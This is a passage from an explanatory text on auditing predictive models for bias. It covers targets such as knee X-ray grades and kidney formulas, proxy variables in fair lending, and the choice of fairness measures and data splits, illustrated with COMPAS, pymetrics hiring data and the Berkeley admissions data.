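Medical specialists' measures can also be biased, so a team that replaces billing data with specialists' judgment after the cost case might still train its system on a biased measure. Research on osteoarthritis of the knee has shown this. Radiologists grade the damage visible on an X-ray using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Doctors could conclude that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

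However, the grade might be at fault. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* traces the grade to 1950s research on white patients only. The computer scientist Emma Pierson led a 2021 study that tested whether the grade was the problem. Her team used 25,049 X-rays to train a model to predict how much pain each patient had reported in the X-rayed knee, rather than to copy radiologists' grades, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*.

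The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients with equally severe damage. The gap shrank by 9% when they judged severity by the radiologists' grades and by 43% when they used the model's score. The grades accounted for only 16% of the gap in pain between income groups and 8% of the gap between education groups. According to slides on the study at the National Academies, the model's score accounted for 2.0 times as much of the income gap and 3.6 times as much of the education gap.

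The model's only input was the X-ray, so its predictions had to come from something in the image. This is good evidence that the grades leave out something related to pain, but it doesn't identify what. A model could pick up signs of who the patient is and predict more pain without finding more damage. Anyone who repeats the approach should therefore check that the score also predicts pain within each racial group. Models trained on a diverse set of patients also did better than models trained on an equally large but less diverse set.

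A low grade can affect treatment. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) links the standard approach to missed knee replacements and greater opioid use. In the researchers' simulation of patients with severe pain, replacing the radiologist's grade with the model's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that would qualify for surgery. The simulation did not test whether the operations would help these patients.

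Convenience mattered here too, because according to the slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading attached, but X-rays with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find. A developer who used the radiologists' readings as labels would have built a model that missed what the grade misses, and the model would have seemed successful because it agreed with radiologists.

### The race term in kidney function estimates

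Kidney specialists deliberately included race in formulas that estimate kidney function. Doctors rarely measure directly how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reports that earlier studies found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured kidney function. The specialists who wrote two widely used formulas, including the standard one from 2009, therefore added a term that raised the estimate for Black patients.

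They included the term because, without some adjustment, the formula would on average make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, which could lead to needless worry or the wrong dose of a drug. But the term applied an average difference to every patient whom a clinic recorded as Black, and race is a social category. It also made kidney disease harder to spot in Black patients, because the same blood result gave them a healthier-looking number. That can delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or a place on a transplant list.

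In July 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, biostatisticians and laboratory specialists among its members. They spent ten months comparing the options, looking at consequences for patients as well as accuracy, and advised every laboratory in the country to adopt a new formula without race immediately:

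estimate = 142 × min(*S*/κ, 1)^α × max(*S*/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

Here *S* is the creatinine level, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A woman of 50 with a creatinine level of 1.2 gets an estimate of about 55, whatever her race. Doctors commonly treat a result below 60 as a sign of kidney disease, and a race term that raised her estimate by a tenth would have put her above 60.

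The specialists couldn't just delete the term from the old formula. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites evidence that doing so without changing the other numbers underestimates kidney function more in Black adults. The new formula has different numbers throughout, but according to the review *Cystatin C*, it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others, for whom the 2009 formula was more accurate.

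Applied to the US population, the new formula gives 26.9 million people with chronic kidney disease, down from 29.6 million under the old one. Some of those no longer counted may really have the disease. Choosing between the formulas is therefore partly a choice about which patients should bear the errors, and knowledge of kidneys alone can't settle that.

A better measurement would reduce the conflict. Doctors can also test for cystatin C, a blood protein whose level doesn't appear to depend on race. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that a race-free formula using both creatinine and cystatin C matches measured kidney function better and has a smaller gap between racial groups. But the cystatin C test costs more, and many clinics don't offer it. The European laboratory federation has kept the 2009 formula but leaves out the values for Black patients, and it too recommends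 more testing for cystatin C.

These estimates can easily end up in an AI system. If a hospital trains a model to predict kidney disease using labels from old laboratory reports, the race term is part of the target, even if the developers remove race from the inputs.

### Questions to answer before training

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. An expert could easily answer yes without checking, so they should work through more specific questions and write down the evidence for each answer.

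- What do the people who will use the score want to know, and what will the model predict? The expert should describe each in one sentence. If the sentences differ, the name of the score should match the second.

- What has to happen before a case appears in the records? A patient may have to notice a symptom, reach a clinic, persuade a doctor and get a test, and some groups drop out at each step. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint for students, recommend drawing such causes as a diagram. Data alone usually can't show which diagram is right, so the team needs people who know the field.

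- Whose judgment does the target contain? If it is a grade, a rating or the result of a formula, the expert should find out who devised it, which people they studied and whether it already adjusts for race or sex.

- Among people with the same value of the target, do some groups fare worse on a measure from a different source? Laboratory results exposed the problem with costs, and patients' own reports exposed the problem with knee grades. If no second source exists, the team should collect one for a sample before it trains anything.

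- What else could the model predict, and whom would it select? *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets on a small sample. In a test on the cost problem it used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Someone who knows the field still has to suggest the alternatives.

- If the target is wrong, who gets hurt and how would anyone find out? A patient whom a programme never contacts has no reason to complain.

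- Who chose this target, and what evidence would make them give it up? Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who set the objective and which alternatives they considered. It is better to settle this before training, while changing the target still costs little.

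## Reviewing the input variables for proxies

A lender can choose a sound target for its model and remove race from the application form, and the model may still sort people by race, because a postcode or first name can act as a proxy for it. American lenders have worked on this problem for decades. The law has forbidden them to discriminate for about fifty years, and for most of that time they have used statistical models to decide who gets credit. They seldom talk about how they check those models, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and third parties, such as vendors, who know the work.

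### The law behind the reviews

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in any kind of credit. A third law requires lenders to publish mortgage data, which helps regulators and plaintiffs spot discrimination. A fourth requires lenders to serve poorer neighbourhoods. Companies that only sell credit scores fall outside these rules.

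Disparate treatment is when a lender decides by a protected trait, and disparate impact is when a rule that looks neutral hits one group harder without good reason. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out lenders' duties under the 1974 Equal Credit Opportunity Act in Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), reprints the wording that applied until July 2026. Under that wording, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Lenders therefore had reason to look for inputs that stand in for a protected trait, and for another model that would serve the business about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

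### From risk ratings to red, yellow and green lists

Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a team in charge of fair lending. The team first rates each model by its risk to customers. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the deepest review, and models that affect customers less directly get a lighter one.

Next, the team removes the protected traits from the model's inputs. Lawyers and credit specialists then judge whether each remaining variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. Missed payments obviously have one. The brand of an applicant's phone might also predict repayment, but a reviewer would struggle to explain to a refused customer why it should count.

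The team uses statistics to measure how strongly each variable correlates with a protected trait. It usually has to estimate race first, because lenders generally have applicants' own answers only for mortgages. Many lenders use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. The CFPB indicated in a white paper that lenders could test their models this way. The method misclassifies many people, and Black and colleagues point out that having an accepted estimate gives lenders a reason not to ask people directly.

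The team then sorts the variables into what a former regulator called "green and yellow and red lists". Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Lenders investigate the yellow variables and ban the red ones. A high correlation can flag a variable, but people decide whether the business reason for using it is good enough.

The experts' judgement is limited by their intuition, and variables that lenders have always used tend to look reasonable. One interviewee's bank often skipped statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because staff weren't sure what they would change afterwards.

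Elsewhere, teams go on to test the outcomes of the riskiest models. They compare groups by impact ratio or average score and decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. Regulators never prescribed a test or a threshold, so each firm chose its own. At one institution, staff compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and rated the model low-risk if it didn't make the disparity worse. This comparison has the same problem as a biased target. If a group has had to borrow at higher interest rates, for instance, its past defaults partly reflect the cost of the loans.

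### Keeping, dropping or replacing a variable

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two racial groups, A and B. (The numbers are invented.) In each group, 70 applicants have a steady income. Of these, 60 in group A and 40 in group B have lived at the same address for at least three years. In both groups, 95% of these long-term residents would repay a loan, compared with 40% of the more recent movers with a steady income. Of the applicants without a steady income, 20% would repay. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying, as estimated by its model, is at least 75%.

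With both variables, the model approves only long-term residents with a steady income. If the bank drops time at address, the model can no longer distinguish long-term residents from movers. Because 79% of all applicants with a steady income repay, it approves everyone in that group.

A credit specialist might suggest that the bank use records of rent and mortgage payments instead, since staying at the same address may predict repayment mainly because it shows that someone keeps up with the rent. Suppose 60 of the steady earners in group A have a clean record and 56 of those would repay, while in group B 50 have a clean record and 43 of those would repay.

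| Inputs to the model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Impact ratio | Correct decisions | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and time at address | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 83.5% | 5% |
| Income only | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 79.5% | 21% |
| Income and housing payments | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 82.5% | 10% |

A decision is correct when the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Dropping time at address closes the gap, but 18 of the 30 extra borrowers in group B then default, which hurts them as well as the bank. If the bank keeps it, it refuses 12 steady earners in group B who would have repaid, compared with 4 in group A. Time at address is more than a proxy for race, because it predicts repayment equally well within each group, and a pure proxy would lose its predictive power there.

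Using housing payments lowers accuracy by one percentage point and closes half of the gap. Whether that counts as performing "about as well" depends on the measure, because the share of borrowers who default has doubled.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

Most interviewees described a simple way of looking for alternatives, called drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model, compares the results, and repeats this for each of the others. A few firms built thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the one with the smallest gap among those that performed within 1–2% of the original. One engineer said their firm's lawyers approved this method because it used demographic data only to score the finished candidates.

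How much performance to give up for fairness is a business decision. Fair lending staff advise, but an executive can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Some firms would give up nothing, and one interviewee called the arguments over performance "the source of half of my misery in life". Another described modellers who would turn down an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because theirs scored 0.5. Yet lenders may let a model in use get 2.5% or even 5% worse before they retrain it, and this interviewee wondered why they couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

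Firms also disagreed on how to measure performance. Some used accuracy, some forecast the dollars they would lose, and some used the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class, such as people who repay, above a random member of the other. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Fear of disparate treatment made proxies harder to find. Many lenders kept race data away from their modellers so that nobody could build race into a model. At some firms the modellers couldn't see the bias test results either, so they knew they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might be able to infer the demographic data. One engineer said this kind of separation was part of why they left their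 job. Some firms have begun to let the same team finish its best model and then analyse the disparities.

Many lenders also avoid methods that use race data during training because they think the law forbids them. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law, but cautious firms that follow it are left with the weakest tools.

### What regulators' visits achieved

Examiners routinely visit lenders and check for discrimination whether or not anyone suspects it, while the regulator of American employers mostly waits for a worker to complain. The interviewees worried more about these visits than about lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the firm documented its search for fairer models to show examiners that it had done the work. An interviewee who had looked at insurance, where no one required such work, didn't see regular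 bias testing.

For this reason Black and colleagues give routine supervision most of the credit for lenders' practices. They also found that it limited those practices. Firms mostly tested credit models for race and sex, although the law protects other traits too, because examiners seemed satisfied with that. Vague expectations allowed some firms to try better methods, while others put their effort into memos justifying the gaps they had found. One interviewee contrasted wanting to look as if "we're trying here" with wanting to find a better model.

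The interviews are good evidence of what motivates people inside these firms, but they can't show how many more creditworthy applicants got loans as a result. The researchers didn't interview anyone from a small lender or a state regulator, and people may have described their employers' practices favorably. Supervision also depends on who is in charge. Before the CFPB changed any rule, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based on statistics alone.

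### The change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, after the researchers had finished their interviews, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. In the official text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Bureau argued that the 1974 law, unlike those on employment and housing, contains no language about the effects of a practice, and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports instead. It also worried that lenders might consider race to avoid being sued, or avoid cheaper and newer methods because they couldn't predict the effect on each group.

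Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from opponents, but the Bureau adopted its proposal unchanged. Many opponents argued that the law's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex covers effects, and that the disparate impact doctrine matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this law prohibits disparate impact. The Bureau maintained that no other court had issued a specific holding on the question either, but Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that the law does.

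The new rule still bans neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to favour or harm a group, so a lender still needs to know which of its variables stand in for race. But it no longer has the main federal reason to test outcomes and look for fairer models in credit cards, car loans and other lending outside housing. For mortgages, plaintiffs can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department proposed in January to repeal its own rules on disparate impact. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too.

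In September 2026, however, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

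The federal change took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a court in Washington to annul it, but not to suspend it in the meantime. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed a second suit, which their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Both suits were pending at the end of October.

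Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* interprets the Bureau as allowing lenders to keep testing voluntarily, including by estimating applicants' race and monitoring outcomes by group. But one lawyer told the researchers that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, since it may produce evidence of a disparity that the firm has to explain. If the interviewees were right about their employers' motives, many firms will now search less.

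### Proxies that work together

Drop-one analysis has a technical flaw that changing the law would not fix. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works, and most interviewees thought complex models needed something better.

However, inputs that are each weakly correlated with group membership can together predict it well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and that each is yes for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The groups are the same size, and within each group the inputs are unrelated to one another. Each input has a correlation of only 0.2 with group membership, so a reviewer might pass them all. Guessing an applicant's group from one input is right 60% of the time, but guessing from the number of yeses across all 20 is right 81% of the time. The best guess is still right 81% of the time after any one input is removed.

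Some variables reveal group membership only when a model combines them. In a hypothetical city, group A is split equally between renters in the north and homeowners in the south, and group B is split equally between homeowners in the north and renters in the south. Half of each group rents and half of each group lives in the north, so neither variable correlates with group membership, but a model that uses both can determine every resident's group.

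Removing variables one at a time can miss proxies that duplicate each other. If an applicant's postcode and the branch where they bank carry the same information, removing either one changes almost nothing, because the retrained model uses the other. The lender would wrongly conclude that neither variable contributes to the gap. It would have to remove both at once to see their effect.

A better check is to train a second model to predict the protected trait from all the inputs at once. If the second model succeeds, information about the trait is also available to the lending model, even if no single input correlates strongly with it. This doesn't show whether the lending model uses that information or which inputs the lender should change.

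### Ranking the attributes of medical data

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built this kind of check into G-AUDIT, a method for medical data (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). They use it to look for shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in a dataset but have nothing to do with the medical question. For example, if most of the X-rays of a disease come from one hospital, a model can learn to recognise the hospital's mark on the film.

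G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute alone reveals about the label:

utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. The researchers also adjust the score for the number of categories. Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. The researchers train a model to predict it from the image, text or record, and test the model on cases it didn't see in training. Where the disease alters the data, they train separate models for cases with the same diagnosis, so that a model can't predict the attribute just by detecting the disease. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a likely shortcut.

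The first test used 25,331 images of skin lesions that a model would classify as malignant or benign. The riskiest attributes were the year, height and width of the image, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities above 0.86. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, yet traces of the original size remained, and size can reveal the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of zero, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis. (A model could still be less accurate on dark skin for other reasons.)

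To estimate how much damage a shortcut with a utility of only 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real attributes, and trained a model. When they tested the model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong answer, its AUC fell by about 0.2, a rough upper limit on that damage.

The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records, which a model would check for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can act as a proxy for both, because at this hospital all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Someone who knew the hospital would see at once that a model relying on specialty could still treat groups differently.

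The third dataset shows most clearly why the scores can't replace an expert. It held the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, with 40 variables for predicting who would die. Missing temperature readings and ventilator use were both highly detectable. Both may be associated with death, but an intensive care doctor would interpret them very differently. Patients on ventilators are often gravely ill, so it makes sense for a model to use that fact. A missing temperature may reflect a ward's routine, and a model that relies on it could fail when the nurses change that routine. As Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge, a real cause of the outcome can score as high as a flaw in the data, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell them apart. The method also ranks only recorded attributes, so experts need to suggest what to record before they judge the results.

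## Choosing the groups, comparisons and fairness measures

After checking the target and the inputs, a team has to decide which groups to compare, on which cases and by which measure. A system can pass one reasonable test and fail another, as the bank's model did in the loan example. Collecting more data doesn't remove this conflict.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind is about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score meant the same for both races, because about the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision,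 and both sets of figures were correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. The proof rearranges the formula for precision from the loan example:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, it was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor was 1.04 for one group and 0.64 for the other. If precision and the true positive rate are the same for both, the false positive rate has to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. With a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 65%, for instance, it would be 45% against 28%. Moving the cut-off score doesn't help, because wherever precision is equal, the error rates can't all be. (The base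 rates come from records that depend on policing, so a criminologist might doubt that the real difference is as large as 12 points.)

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for these systems in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score should also be the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and the same in both groups among people who don't.

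The core of the argument is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, and therefore *p* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *y*

The other two conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups. Two groups with different values of *p* can then both satisfy the equation only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, for example by giving everybody the same score, though such a model would be useless. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of experienced judges would face the same conflict.

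### Harms and legitimate differences

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A domain expert can help choose a fairness measure by explaining what happens to people after each kind of error. If judges use a risk score in sentencing, a false positive can mean a longer sentence. But the American federal courts use a score to help decide who gets more support after conviction. A false positive there wastes some staff time, while a false negative leaves someone without help. A team might reasonably insist on equal false positive rates for the first score and equal true positive rates for the second.

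Experts can also estimate how much worse one error is than the other. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If it is *r* times as bad, flagging a person is worthwhile when their chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 28% for the lowest estimate and about 6% for an *r* of 15, so experts who disagree about *r* would treat many defendants differently. Their estimates also depend on whose losses they count.

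An expert must also judge which differences between groups are a legitimate reason for different outcomes. A hospital hiring surgeons can fairly exclude applicants without a medical degree and compare selection rates among the rest. This comparison tests for conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. People rarely object to requiring a medical degree, but they disagree about whether an unbroken career or a "good cultural fit" is a legitimate requirement.

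### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

American employment regulators rely mainly on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works substantially against a group. The gap should also be too large to put down to chance, which the two-sample test checks:

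*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s* × (1 − *s*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

The two groups have selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *s* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If there were no real difference, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about one time in twenty.

Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for a job. The impact ratio is 0.5 and *z* is 4.3, so the tool fails on both measures. If it recommends 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is still 0.5, but *z* is only 1.3, so the difference could be due to chance.

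Now suppose the same tool also screens for a second job, where the figures are reversed.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives an example in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. An auditor who pools the two jobs finds perfect equality, but anyone who knows the labour market would see that more recommendations for warehouse work don't make up for fewer in finance.

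### Four million job applications

This happened at pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers usually reject the second group without human review.

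For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. When all applications are pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had also pooled all applications in an earlier analysis and reached the same conclusion.

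The federal guidelines on employee selection call for an analysis of each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race, comparing each group with the group selected at the highest rate.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
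| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction is needed because some positions will fail by chance in hundreds of tests. The researchers used a standard method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. They point out that the uncorrected figures may matter too, since a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing all the others.

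The positions that failed after correction received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended every group for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Even pooling positions only by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which narrowly passes, although 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction. To catch this, an auditor would have had to know that "computing jobs" is a statistical category and that people apply to individual positions.

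The company had tried to prevent this. Outside researchers it paid to inspect seven of its models found that it had trained them under a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues didn't establish why so many models failed in use. The people who applied for a job may have differed from those the company had tested the model on.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race, and the researchers didn't know whom the employers finally hired. They also had no evidence of who would have done the jobs well, so they can't say whether an employer could defend its model as necessary for the business. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the law. The finding that pooling hides failures doesn't depend on any of this, and it matters for regulators. The official guidance on New York City's audit law for hiring tools,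 for example, seems to let auditors merge data from several employers.

Testing each position separately can also miss what happens to one person across many applications. Of the applicants who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, so the same results count against them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which 108 large firms received fictitious applications and their rejections looked independent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive, while some real applicants are weaker than others and would be rejected more often anywhere.

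### The Berkeley admissions data

Splitting the data can also make a gap disappear. In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues then looked at each department. Few showed a significant gap, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. The six largest show the pattern, in figures from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*:

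| Department | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Across the six departments, about 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants were admitted. Men applied in large numbers to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, while women mainly applied to departments that rejected most applicants. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* recalculates the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

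If the four-fifths rule applied to admissions, department A would fail it, with men as the disadvantaged group. Men's admission rate was 0.76 times the women's, and *z* for the difference is about 4. But only 108 women applied there, and they may have been unusually strong candidates.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that only the best-prepared women dared to apply to engineering schools at the time. If so, a department that treated everyone alike would have admitted women at a higher rate than men, and equal rates could be a sign of discrimination. More generally, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that the usual reading of the data assumes no hidden factor influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision. The admission rates can't show whether that is true, but a professor who had read the applications might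 know.

### How to decide on a split

Splitting the data revealed bias in the pymetrics case but an innocent explanation for most of the gap in the Berkeley case. The arithmetic is the same in both, so the auditor needs to know how the institution works to interpret the result.

It helps to start by identifying who makes the decisions. At Berkeley each department ran its own admissions, and at pymetrics each client filled its own positions. The Berkeley data should therefore be split at least by department and the pymetrics data at least by client, because discrimination against men in one department doesn't make up for discrimination against women in another. But an auditor who doesn't know the institution may not be able to tell who decides, since job titles and organisation charts often don't show it.

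The next step is to ask how people came to be in each category. Choice of department is a mediator, a step on the causal path between a person's sex and the outcome. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) explains that the right comparison depends on whether a disparity that passes through the mediator is justifiable. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes choosing a fairness measure as "a form of causal reasoning in disguise". If applicants choose their department freely, it makes sense to compare them within departments. But if a company's recruiters steer women who ask about sales towards reception, comparing people within each job hides the steering that the auditor should be looking for, and a former receptionist may be the only person who would mention it.

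Even if women chose their departments freely, that may not settle whether the outcome was fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that Bickel and his colleagues themselves concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. An admissions committee could do little about that, but the university could, because it decided how many places and how much money each department got. Splitting the figures by department therefore largely clears the committees, but leaves open whether the university's allocation of places and money was unfair to women.

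*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) uses the Berkeley data to illustrate conditional demographic parity as a measure for European discrimination cases. A company could abuse the measure by adding conditions until the gap vanishes. Each added condition also makes the groups smaller, so real differences stop being statistically significant. The team should therefore agree with its experts on the groups and conditions before anyone sees the results, and publish the overall figures alongside those for each subgroup.

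### Asking people what they think is fair

Few recruiters or loan applicants prefer a particular fairness measure, so researchers have tried to work out what people want from how they talk about cases. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency that has a system for suggesting candidates to its recruiters. They spoke to 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 client companies.

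The interviewers first asked what fairness in hiring meant. They then described a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men, and asked about people's own experiences of unfair treatment. Finally, they asked how a recruiter could check a list of 20 suggested candidates. Most people began by saying that the agency should treat qualified candidates alike, whatever their age or sex. When they had to check a list, they started comparing groups. Several suggested comparing the list with the pool of qualified people, so that if 5 of 25 qualified candidates are women, about one in five people on the list should be women. This measure is called conditional demographic parity, and Kaya and Bogers identify it as one of the key measures for this system.

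Recruiters also said that they read from the top of the list and lose interest, one of them at around the twentieth CV, so a woman in fortieth place is unlikely to be considered. An ordinary selection rate doesn't capture this, which suggests using measures that take rank into account.

The interviewees disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included personality and another included cultural fit, while some job seekers wanted recruiters to consider only the job's requirements. Only one person fully supported equal quotas. Kaya and Bogers warn that even ordinary qualifications can reflect past discrimination, because women may have had fewer chances to acquire them. Seven of the nine job seekers were men. The researchers haven't yet tested the measures on the agency's real lists.

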